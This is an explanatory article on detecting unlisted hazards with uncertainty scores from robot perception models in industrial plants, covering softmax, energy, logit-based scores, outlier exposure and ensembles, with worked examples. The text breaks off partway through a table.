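# Uncertainty-based detection of novel hazards by perception systems in hazardous industrial environments

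## Fixed class lists and the hazards they leave out

A perception system is the part of a robot or vehicle that turns camera images or laser scans into a description of the surroundings, such as where the floor, people and obstacles are. Most learn from images that people have labelled, and they describe everything in the categories of those labels. Some dangers fit none of the categories. Uncertainty-based hazard detection is meant to catch these by measuring how uncertain the system's output is for each part of the scene and raising an alarm where the uncertainty is high. Researchers have worked on the idea mainly for road traffic, where the unlisted objects are things like lost cargo and stray animals. They have studied industrial plants, mines and construction sites much less, although robots now work in some very dangerous ones.

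The Swiss company ANYbotics sells a four-legged inspection robot, ANYmal X, for oil, gas and chemical sites where the air may be explosive. OE Digital reports that its first customers include Equinor and DSM-Firmenich. The robot carries thermal, visual, acoustic and gas sensors to find leaks, overheating and worn equipment, and its nitrogen-filled chambers and flameproof casings stop its electronics from igniting the gas. 中村 (2026), in *危険な現場へ、AIを連れていくには*, dates the announcement of deliveries to 27 October 2026 and notes that areas with a risk of hydrogen, acetylene or dust explosions remain off limits. Such robots are meant to reduce how often people inspect the site, so a hazard that the software misses may go unnoticed for some time.

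A simpler, imaginary robot is making its rounds in a similar plant. Its perception model has four known classes: floor, machine, person and pipe. Solvent has leaked from a pipe joint and spread across the walkway. The model has no class for puddles, and nobody labelled any in the training images.

### From image to label

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image, or to every point of a laser scan. For a camera image, a neural network takes the three colour values at each pixel and outputs four numbers per pixel, called logits, one for each known class. A logit can take any value, and a higher one means that training has linked the appearance of that pixel and its surroundings more strongly to that class.

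A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class *k* and $p_k$ its probability. The pixel receives the label with the highest probability. With invented numbers, a pixel in the middle of the puddle might come out like this:

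| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| floor | 4.0 | 0.76 |
| machine | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| pipe | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| person | 0.0 | 0.01 |

The label is floor, and a route planner that works from the labels will treat the solvent as open walkway.

This arithmetic cannot produce the answer "none of these", because the four probabilities sum to one and leave no share for a fifth possibility. The last step takes the largest value however small its lead, so a split of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 still yields a label. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 3 from every logit in the table gives 1.0, −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A pixel that matches every class badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches floor well, and a wrong label can have a probability close to one.

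Driving researchers know this problem from unlisted objects such as mattresses and deer. According to *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model with a fixed list can ignore the region containing an unlisted object, absorb the object into the background, or force it into the nearest known class. In the plant, a model would probably label the puddle as floor and an abandoned gas cylinder as machine or pipe. Catch-all classes are of limited help. Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street scenes, has two broad classes for leftover "static" and "dynamic" objects, but a model learns such a class from the leftover objects in its training images, and a new object may not look like any of them.

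### Why not make the list longer?

The obvious remedy is to add a puddle class. This can work well for a hazard that somebody has thought of, but images are hard to get. In *SynSpill*, Baranwal, Voelker and colleagues (2025) note that industrial spills are rare, companies treat pictures of them as sensitive, and annotating them is difficult. Their own set from working factories held 150 images, and they used 100 of these to test Qwen2.5-VL, a family of general models that take an image and a written question. They asked each model for a box around each spill, and counted a box as a hit if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Without tuning, the three model sizes reached hit rates of 0.11, 0.15 and 0.24.

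The team then generated 2,000 artificial pictures of spills, for which a person chose plausible locations such as valves and pipe junctions, and tuned the models on these and public photographs. The largest model's detection score on the factory images rose from 0.24 to 0.71. Newer general models may well score higher before tuning than the 2025 models did. But this gain came after people had decided that spills mattered and produced pictures of them, which nobody can do for a hazard no one has thought of.

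Another remedy is open-vocabulary segmentation, which matches regions of an image with class names that users supply as text, so a new class needs no new training images. However, *What You Perceive Is What You Conceive* (2025) observes that existing methods still require somebody to define the list of names by hand in advance.

For *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) sent an ANYmal D, another ANYbotics robot, on 11 missions at three outdoor sites to look for hazardous objects described in text prompts. It detected objects as small as 15 cm. Its map usefully distinguishes ground that appears free of hazards from ground the robot has not yet inspected closely enough. But the evidence that ground is free of hazards comes from views in which the robot could have detected a prompted object and did not. Solvent not mentioned in the prompts would produce the same evidence, so the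 map would gradually mark that spot as clear.

An open-vocabulary model can miss a hazard even when the hazard's name is on its class list. Yan (2026), in *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, trained such a model on 171 class names and tested it on a different list of 150. The overlap between predicted and true regions was below 1% for 51 of the 150 classes, compared with 12 before training, and about half of the 51 received no pixels. The model still produced high-confidence masks because it assigned the pixels to other classes whose names were closer to the training vocabulary. A name's distance in meaning from the nearest training name predicted fairly well which classes would be lost. This is a concern for industry, whose substances and fittings often have names far from everyday vocabulary, although Yan did not test an industrial list.

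Longer and more flexible class lists leave out fewer hazards, but they still leave out some. For those hazards, the model needs a way to signal that its answer is poor.

### New things, new conditions, unusual places

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the data the model was trained on. This covers several situations that call for different responses.

The puddle is an example of what *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls semantic shift, the arrival of a new category, such as a bicycle in front of a model that has no bicycle class. The paper treats this as independent of covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same but other features of the image change. Night-time is the usual example. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, formally define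 covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. They list blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, and more rain or fog than the designers anticipated among its causes. In the plant, covariate shift could be a familiar pump behind steam, under glare, in the dark, or filmed through a dusty lens, which the model may miss even though the right label is on its list.

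A known object can also appear in an unusual place or state, such as a person lying motionless on the floor or a pipe hanging loose from its bracket. The model may label every pixel correctly and the hazard will still be missing from the output, because it lies in how the objects are arranged. *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection* (Mantegazza, 2024) calls such cases contextual anomalies and gives the example of a screw, which is normal in a screw factory and alarming on a food packaging line. Other papers use different terms. Hodge and colleagues use "contextual shift" for a change in the whole setting, such as a car having to take a tunnel because a bridge is closed, and they note that the change may bring new categories, new conditions or both. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of work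 on road obstacles, uses "anomaly" only for rare examples of a known category, such as an odd-looking vehicle, and "OOD object" for things from an entirely unknown category.

Here, a novel hazard is a dangerous object, substance or condition that belongs to none of the known classes. The puddle fits this definition, while the pump in the dark is a known object seen under changed conditions. Changed conditions still matter for detecting novel hazards, because steam and glare also raise a model's uncertainty and can set off the same alarm. The two categories can also overlap, as when steam from a burst pipe hides the machinery behind it and is itself a hazard.

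Novelty and danger are separate properties. Mantegazza observes that screws on the floor can puncture a robot's inflated tyres but are harmless to a drone or a legged robot. A detector of unlisted things will flag a forgotten lunchbox as readily as a pool of acid, without indicating how to respond. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that, in driving, an "unknown" label covers both a deer and a fallen mattress, although a driver should respond to them very differently.

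### Three sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A pixel on the boundary between a grey pipe and a grey floor mixes the two, and more pictures of pipes on floors would not settle which label is right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data could reduce it. If all the pumps in the training images are electric, the model's output for a diesel pump may waver between machine and pipe until the model is trained on pictures of diesel pumps. Shoeb and colleagues regard epistemic uncertainty as the part that normally matters for finding unknown objects, because high total uncertainty may only mean that a familiar pixel is ambiguous. They add that the two are often very difficult to separate in practice because they tend to rise and fall together.

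*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023), by two safety engineers at Bosch, adds a third kind of uncertainty to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds. It is called ontological uncertainty, and it is complete ignorance, within a model, of some relevant aspect of the system. The paper illustrates the three kinds with a universe that appears to contain two planets. An astronomer records the planets' positions many times and estimates the probability of finding each one in a given region. Even if those probabilities were perfect, a planet's exact position at a given moment would still be uncertain, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. The probabilities are estimated from a limited number of observations, and the error in them, which shrinks with every new observation, is epistemic. Then the planets start to move in a way that contradicts the predictions, because there is a third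 planet that the model leaves out. The astronomer needs a different model, since better estimates for two planets will not account for the third.

Gansch and Adee admit that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they call a model with epistemic uncertainty inaccurate and one with ontological uncertainty incorrect. The puddle is a borderline case. Adding a fifth class and pictures of puddles would fix the problem, so one could call the uncertainty epistemic. But no number of extra pictures of floors, machines, people and pipes would create the missing class, and in that sense the uncertainty is ontological. The gap is only in the segmentation model, since everyone who works at the plant knows that solvents leak.

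This distinction affects whether the approach can work. An uncertainty computed from the four class probabilities describes only how the model divides probability among floor, machine, person and pipe. It can reveal a puddle only if the puddle happens to change that division, which is not guaranteed. Gansch and Adee count networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty among the ways of tolerating uncertainty at run time, but they judge that such methods can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build only so much knowledge into a system in advance. They put more trust in monitoring the system in the field and correcting it. Their argument is general and rests on no measurements, so experiments are still needed to show how often unlisted objects raise a model's uncertainty.

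### How to read the test results

In such an experiment, researchers take images with the unknown objects already marked, compute a score map that gives each pixel an uncertainty or novelty score, and check whether the marked pixels score higher than the rest. Most papers summarise the results with three metrics, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a detector scores ten patches of the plant's walkway. Three show the puddle and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The other seven show familiar things and score 0.8, 0.5, 0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

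AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD item scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Three puddle patches and seven familiar ones make 21 pairs. The puddle patch at 0.9 scores higher than all seven familiar patches, the one at 0.7 scores higher than six, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

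Average precision (AP) depends on both precision, the share of flagged items that really are OOD, and recall, the share of OOD items that the detector flags. It is the mean of the precision values at each puddle patch, going down the ranking from the highest score. Here those values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the AP is 0.76.

FPR95 is the share of familiar items wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD items. Lower is better. With only three puddle patches, the detector has to catch all of them to reach 95%, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.4. Two of the seven familiar patches, which score 0.8 and 0.5, then cause false alarms, so FPR95 is 2/7, or about 0.29. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers write detector requirements in this form, as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, because "a robust OOD detector" gives developers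 no specific target.

If the robot covers more ground, there might be 70 familiar patches, ten at each of the seven scores, and still only three of the puddle. AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AP would fall to 0.43 because ten false alarms would rank above the second puddle patch and twenty above the third. Shoeb and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, to AUROC because unknown objects usually fill a tiny part of an image. Real hazards are rarer still, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

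All three figures can also hide a missed object. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of a whole test set before computing them, so an object that covers 10,000 pixels counts a hundred times as much as one that covers 100. A detector can reach 95% recall while missing every pixel of a small object. They therefore also report scores that treat each connected region as one object, whatever its size.

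## Scores from a single prediction

The score map that takes the least computation reuses the logits that a segmentation model already produces. One run of an image through the network, called a forward pass, gives each pixel in the imaginary plant four logits, and a short formula combines them into one number. Researchers mostly use four formulas. Papers differ on the sign, but here a higher value suggests something unfamiliar for all four.

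### Four formulas

The simplest score subtracts the maximum softmax probability from one:

$$1 - \max_k p_k$$

The score is close to zero when one class has almost all the probability, and high when no class has a clear lead. With four classes, its maximum is 0.75, which occurs when a pixel's class probabilities are all 0.25.

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

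With four classes and natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0 to log 4 (about 1.39), and a high value means that the probability is spread evenly. If floor and machine each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If floor has 0.5 and the other three classes share the rest equally, the maximum probability is the same but the entropy is 1.24. An even split between two classes is typical of a border between familiar things, while the wider spread suggests a pixel that fits none of the classes well.

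The maximum logit score is the largest logit with its sign reversed, $-\max_k z_k$, without softmax. A high value means that even the best-matching class matches weakly.

Energy adds up the evidence for all the classes:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The name "energy" comes from physics, where low-energy states are more likely. A high energy means that all the logits are low. With four classes, energy is at most log 4 below the maximum logit score. The two scores are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the others.

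Three invented pixels show how the scores behave. The logits are in the order floor, machine, pipe, person.

| Pixel | Logits | Max. probability | One minus max. | Entropy | Max. logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.03 | −8.0 | −8.00 |
| Uncertain puddle | 2, 1.6, 1.2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.31 | −2.0 | −2.91 |
| Puddle confidently called floor | 6, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −6.0 | −6.01 |

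Any of the four scores would pick out the uncertain puddle pixel. The confident puddle pixel is much harder to detect because its maximum probability and entropy are almost the same as those of real floor. However, its energy is two units higher because its largest logit is 6 instead of 8.

That difference arises because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged but lowers the three energies by 5, to −13.00, −7.91 and −11.01.

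So energy retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) express this as an identity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*: the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the floor pixel that is −8.004 + 8, and for the confident puddle −6.012 + 6. The two terms almost cancel in both cases, so the two-unit gap between the energies disappears from the maximum probability. The paper also gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The maximum probability was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the network's classes, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

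The level of the logits is informative only if it tends to be higher for familiar things. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, because training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of the training examples overall. Training doesn't guarantee this, however, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when 5 is added to every logit. If a network output (7, 6.6, 6.2, 6) for the uncertain puddle, the puddle's energy would be −7.91, practically the same as that of ordinary floor. Energy would therefore miss this pixel, while entropy would flag it because the model could hardly tell the four classes apart.

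Energy usually does better in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on six collections of foreign images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images. On average, 51% of the foreign images passed as familiar under maximum softmax probability and 33% under energy, but energy had the lower AUROC on two of the six collections. These tests used whole images, and segmentation is harder because the foreign object is only part of a familiar scene.

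Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit for a different reason. When a class list is long, many classes look alike, and a network may divide its probability among them even when the object is familiar. If the plant's list had separate entries for centrifugal pumps, piston pumps and compressors, an ordinary pump could get a low maximum probability just because its exact type was hard to see, but its largest logit could still be high. The maximum logit reduced FPR95 from 0.34 to 0.27 on simulated street scenes containing foreign objects, and from 0.25 to 0.14 on real driving images.

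Every method tested had poor average precision, at 0.11 or less, because the foreign objects covered so few pixels. Using the probability of a catch-all background class as the score gave an AUROC of only 0.59 on the simulated scenes, not much better than chance. This is more evidence against relying on a catch-all class to detect unknown objects.

### Borders and rare classes

Much of what these scores flag is familiar. A pixel on the border between the floor and a machine contains some of each, so its logits might be (7.5, 7.5, 1, 1), which gives a maximum probability of 0.50. By this score, the pixel looks nearly as novel as the uncertain puddle and far more novel than the confident one. A threshold low enough to catch the confident puddle would also flag the outlines of every machine and pipe in the image.

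The energy score for this border pixel is −8.19, which is lower than for ordinary floor. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a possible "hand-off", in which one class's logit rises as the other's falls, so the largest logit stays high throughout. They suggest this is why the maximum logit produced fewer false alarms at borders than softmax did. It still produced many, since both logits can fall at a border. With logits of (4, 4, 1, 1), the energy is −4.74, and the border again looks more novel than the confidently classified puddle.

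Rare classes cause a different problem. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that each predicted class has its own typical range of maximum logits. In its street-scene model, an unknown object labelled as road could have a higher maximum logit than a real train. The model probably learned stronger evidence for roads because they fill much of the training images, while trains seldom appear. In a plant, people might be similarly rare in the training images, and a single threshold would then flag workers as unknown but accept a puddle labelled as floor.

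Their remedy compares each pixel with others that received the same label. From the training images they compute the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the maximum logit over all pixels that the model assigns to class *c*. A new pixel with that label and maximum logit *L* then gets

$$S = \frac{L - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

and a low value of *S* suggests an unknown object. Say that pixels labelled floor have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and pixels labelled person a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A worker with a maximum logit of 5 scores 0, which is entirely typical. The confident puddle, with 6, scores −2.5. The raw logits would have ranked the worker as the stranger of the two.

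Jung and colleagues then replace the scores in a band around each predicted border with averages from the neighbouring pixels outside the band, working inwards in four steps, and finally smooth the whole map. The table shows their results with one network on 100 street images containing real obstacles, filmed with the same kind of set-up as the training images.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
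| Maximum softmax probability | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Entropy | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Maximum logit | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Standardised maximum logit | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| The same, with border correction and smoothing | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The standardisation accounts for nearly all of the fall in false alarms and adds little processing time. On a desktop graphics card, it raised the time per image from 60.5 to 61.4 milliseconds, and the border correction and smoothing raised it to 75.0. These later steps depend on the standardisation, because averaging neighbouring scores makes little sense if scores are not comparable across classes. When applied to raw maximum logits, they lowered average precision slightly.

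Jung and colleagues also tested how alarms affect the rest of the model's output. They set each score's threshold to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, then ran the model on ordinary street images and counted every flagged pixel as "unknown". They measured the effect with mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over the classes. The model's mIoU was 80% without any alarm and 69% with their full method. It fell to 26% with the maximum logit and 19% with maximum softmax probability, so a robot using either of these simple scores at that threshold would have lost most of its usable map.

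Smoothing can erase obstacles so small that they look like noise, which in a plant could include the first drops of a leak. The class averages come from the training images and may not suit other surroundings. On a more varied set of 60 road photographs from the web, the full method still had an FPR95 of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the maximum logit, and average precision hardly changed. Standardisation also cannot distinguish a puddle pixel from typical floor if both have the same maximum logit.

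### Energy-Aware NECO

A network's last step is to compute each pixel's logits from its features, a longer list of numbers that may contain signs of novelty missing from the logits. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) combines features and logits. NECO is an earlier method that relies on neural collapse, the tendency of the features of familiar things to settle, late in training, into an orderly arrangement along a limited number of directions.

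The method collects features from familiar validation images and finds their mean $\mu$ and their main directions of variation. For a new pixel with features *h*, it measures how much of the distance from the mean lies along those directions:

$$\frac{\lVert P(h-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

Here *P* is the projection onto the main directions. A value near 1 means the pixel differs from the average only in ways that familiar pixels also do, and a low value means it departs in some new direction. This ratio can miss a simple anomaly whose features lie along familiar directions, so the method adds energy as a second signal. It standardises both on the familiar images, weights the ratio 0.6 and energy 0.4, and sets their signs so that a high total suggests novelty.

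The test used miniMUAD, a small subset of a driving dataset, chosen to keep extreme light and weather from obscuring the effect of unknown objects. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for the ratio alone and 0.817 for energy alone, so the two signals seem to complement each other modestly. Entropy from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, had an AUROC of 0.812.

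The ranking changed at a threshold that caught 98% of the unknown pixels, where the ensemble raised fewer false alarms than the combined score. The paper's likely explanation is that energy is high for some difficult but familiar pixels, while averaging over several networks makes those pixels' scores more stable. Someone concerned about missed hazards might well choose a threshold in that range. The paper does not report average precision, which reflects how rare unknown pixels are.

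The method takes less computation than an ensemble, which runs several networks on every image. It needs only one forward pass and some arithmetic on features the network has already computed. The paper gives no running times, so it is unclear how much time this would save on a robot's own computer.

### Training on stand-ins

All the scores described so far leave the network unchanged. Outlier exposure retrains it to be uncertain about examples of things outside the class list. These examples are stand-ins for the real unknowns, which nobody has pictures of.

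Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, borrowed theirs from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They discarded pictures containing anything on their street-scene class list, such as people and cars, which left 46,751. They then continued training an existing network for four rounds, mixing about one borrowed picture with every ten street scenes. The loss has two parts:

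$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-in}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right]$$

For a familiar pixel, the loss is small when the correct class *y* has a high probability, as in ordinary training. A stand-in pixel has no correct class, and its loss is smallest when all *K* classes have the same probability, which is also when entropy is highest. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

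If the puddle pixels from the table were stand-ins, the confident one would have a loss of 4.26 and the uncertain one 1.46, close to the minimum of 1.39. Training would therefore mainly correct the confident mistake. Ideally, the network would also become less confident about unknown things that were not among the stand-ins.

On street images containing lost cargo and similar obstacles, Chan and colleagues raised the average precision of the entropy score from 0.46 to 0.76 and cut FPR95 from 0.35 to 0.09. The network's mIoU on ordinary street scenes fell from 0.90 to 0.89. A weaker network's average precision rose less, from 0.36 to 0.51, and its mIoU fell more, from 0.80 to 0.76.

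Shoeb and colleagues found the same benefit in a segmentation model built on DINOv2, a newer general-purpose image network trained on unlabeled pictures. They tested entropy on two sets of road obstacles before and after this kind of training. Average precision rose from 0.43 to 0.82 on one set and from 0.37 to 0.85 on the other, while mIoU fell by about two percentage points. The F1 score for whole objects, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.15 to 0.39 and from 0.30 to 0.59, so even the retrained model often missed obstacles, found only parts of them or raised false alarms.

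### Regions that every class rejects

A newer family of segmentation models can give a pixel a low score for every class at once, which softmax probabilities do not allow. Mask2Former, the best-known of them, first proposes regions and then classifies each region as a whole. Every proposal *n* consists of a mask $M_n$, which gives each pixel a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and a set of class probabilities $P_n$. A pixel's score for class *k* is the sum over all proposals:

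$$L_k = \sum_n P_n(k)\,M_n$$

If no mask covers a pixel, all its class scores are close to zero.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, turned this property into a novelty score. They noticed that most proposals specialise in one class and can find it without help from the others, so that the model behaves much like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers. A pixel is unknown if all of them answer no, and the method's name stands for "rejected by all":

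$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_k \tanh(L_k)$$

The tanh function keeps each class's contribution below 1. An ordinary floor pixel with class scores of (0.98, 0, 0, 0) has an RbA score of −0.75. A puddle pixel that no proposal covers, with class scores of (0.05, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02), has a higher RbA score of −0.14, which marks it as more novel. A pixel on the border between floor and machine might have class scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The contributions from the two classes add up to give an RbA score of −0.92, so the border no longer looks novel.

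The effect shows in the false alarms. On the street images that Jung and colleagues used, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 0.22 and RbA had one of 0.11, with the same network and no stand-ins, although their average precision was similar. Performance also depends heavily on the underlying network. When Nayal and colleagues replaced its image-processing part with an older convolutional design, RbA's FPR95 without stand-ins was 0.76.

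RbA also works with outlier exposure. Nayal and colleagues cut objects out of 300 COCO pictures, pasted them into street scenes, and used a loss that lowers every class score on the pasted pixels. They retrained only 0.21% of the network's parameters. Average precision on the same street images rose from 0.61 to 0.71 and FPR95 fell to 0.06, while mIoU fell only from 82.25% to 82.20%. However, Shoeb and colleagues lost 2.5 percentage points of mIoU in their own experiments with RbA, so a plant operator should not assume that retraining will preserve mIoU. Shoeb and colleagues add that RbA and its relatives work only with this type of network, and that some versions are too large to run in real time on a vehicle.

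### What the model learns from the stand-ins

Outlier exposure depends on the model learning something general from its stand-in outliers, but it may learn only features specific to them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that hard edges, odd orientation and light from the wrong direction can make pasted objects too easy to find. These clues are unrelated to whether an object is unknown. A model trained on pasted objects could therefore learn to detect pasting, and it would still score very well if the test images also contained pasted objects. Shoeb and colleagues left one popular test set out of their survey for this reason.

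Even realistic stand-ins are biased in what they depict. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) use probability theory to explain why in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*. A detector trained to separate ordinary data from stand-ins in effect estimates how common an input is among the ordinary data, divided by how common it is among the stand-ins. A low ratio signals an anomaly. An input that resembles the stand-ins will get a low ratio, but one that is rare in both collections has a ratio of two tiny numbers, which could be high or low.

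A puddle is in that position if the stand-ins are COCO objects. Furniture, food and animals are solid and have outlines, and a model trained to give high uncertainty on them may learn a general representation of "object" that also covers a fallen toolbox or a gas cylinder. A film of clear solvent has little outline, and much of its appearance comes from the floor beneath it. The large gains on lost cargo are therefore weak evidence that the method will detect spills, steam or dust.

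There is some evidence on how much the choice matters. In the 2020 experiments, unlabelled objects from the street scenes made poor stand-ins because they were too few in kind and too tied to that dataset. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes and a second model to check that each object had appeared. They then trained a detector that draws boxes around objects, with one additional class for the unknown. On real images of road obstacles, it found 85% of the obstacles. A detector trained without the painted objects found 26%, even when any box it drew counted as a detection.

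On web photographs with other viewpoints and whole flocks of animals, the trained detector found 57% of the unknown objects, compared with 61% for the untrained one, but raised less than a fifth as many false alarms. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weaker result to how much these photographs differed from their training scenes, which never had more than three painted objects. They also found that accurate boxes around the stand-ins mattered more than their number or what they depicted. This suggests that a model can learn more than the look of particular stand-ins, at least when the unknown thing is also an object that fits in a box.

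Even when outlier exposure works, it changes what the uncertainty means. Shoeb and colleagues observe that it turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, because the model has seen the stand-ins and learned to treat them as ambiguous. They ask whether such examples are still out-of-distribution. For a plant, the practical question is whether the next unlisted hazard will resemble anything in the stand-in collection, and a test on objects similar to the stand-ins cannot show this.

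## Disagreement between repeated predictions

Networks trained on the same images usually give similar outputs for things those images show well. They may differ on things the images don't cover, such as the puddle in the imaginary plant, because training doesn't determine the output there. A detector can use the size of the difference as its novelty score. This method doesn't need example objects to stand in for unknown hazards, so it doesn't depend on new hazards resembling those examples. But it requires several predictions per image, and they have to differ mainly where the image shows something unfamiliar.

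### Three ways to draw several predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that no unit depends too heavily on a few others. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on. Each forward pass then uses a slightly different network, so ten passes over one image give ten slightly different sets of class probabilities for every pixel.

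Petschnigg and Pilz (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Point Cloud Segmentation*, labelled laser scans of a car plant with 50 passes per scan. They applied dropout only before the last three layers, because performance fell considerably when they placed it earlier in the network. This placement can also save time, since the earlier layers produce the same output on every pass and a program needs to compute it only once.

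A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights, so each ends up different. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) used ensembles of five. Its basic network has 15.8 million parameters, so five networks have 79 million, which take up about 316 megabytes at four bytes each. That is modest, but an ensemble of five much larger networks would also need five times the memory of one.

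Test-time augmentation runs one ordinary network on altered copies of the image, such as a mirror image or an enlarged version. The program then reverses the alteration on each output so that the pixels line up. The alterations should be ones used in training. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) left out random noise because it made the results much worse. The likely reason is that the training images had not included any noise.

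The costs for typical settings are as follows.

| Method | Networks to train | Sets of weights | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout, ten samples | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test-time augmentation, three sizes, each with its mirror image | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Smith and Ferrie found that the time per image rises roughly in proportion to the number of samples. A network that takes 60 milliseconds for one pass would need 0.6 seconds for ten, during which a robot walking at one metre per second covers 60 centimetres. Running the passes in parallel is faster but takes more memory. Running them one after another needs little extra memory, because the program can update running averages with each prediction and then discard it. With such a method, Smith and Ferrie fitted up to 20 samples on a single graphics card with 12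 gigabytes of memory.

### Splitting the entropy

Call each of the *M* predictions a member, whether it comes from a dropout pass, a separate network or an altered image. Member *m* gives class *k* the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, and the average over all members is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

The entropy of this average, $H(\bar p)$, measures the total uncertainty. It is the same formula as for a single prediction, applied to the averaged probabilities. Since $\bar p$ is itself an average, one can write its entropy as

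$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\log \bar p_k$$

The average of the members' own entropies looks almost the same, but has each member's probability inside the logarithm:

$$A = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\log p_k^{(m)}$$

Subtracting *A* from the total leaves the mutual information:

$$I = H(\bar p) - A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\log\frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}$$

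For each member, the inner sum measures how far its probabilities lie from the average. The sum is never negative, and is zero only when the member's probabilities equal the average. So *I* is zero if all members give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. The name comes from information theory. If someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its probabilities, *I* is the amount of information that the member's identity gives about the label.

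Researchers interpret *I* as epistemic uncertainty because, in the Bayesian view, each member is one of many networks that fit the training data about equally well. If these networks give different probabilities for a pixel, the data have not determined its class, and suitable extra data would rule out some of the networks. The average member entropy *A* is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew which network was right, so researchers interpret it as aleatoric.

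This interpretation of disagreement assumes that the ensemble members are a fair sample of the networks that fit the data. Five networks are a very small sample, and in test-time augmentation all copies of the input go through the same network, so they sample only one.

An example with three pixels, two classes (floor and machine) and two members shows how the split works. With base-2 logarithms, the total is measured in bits and cannot exceed 1.

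| Pixel | Member 1 (floor / machine) | Member 2 (floor / machine) | Total | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
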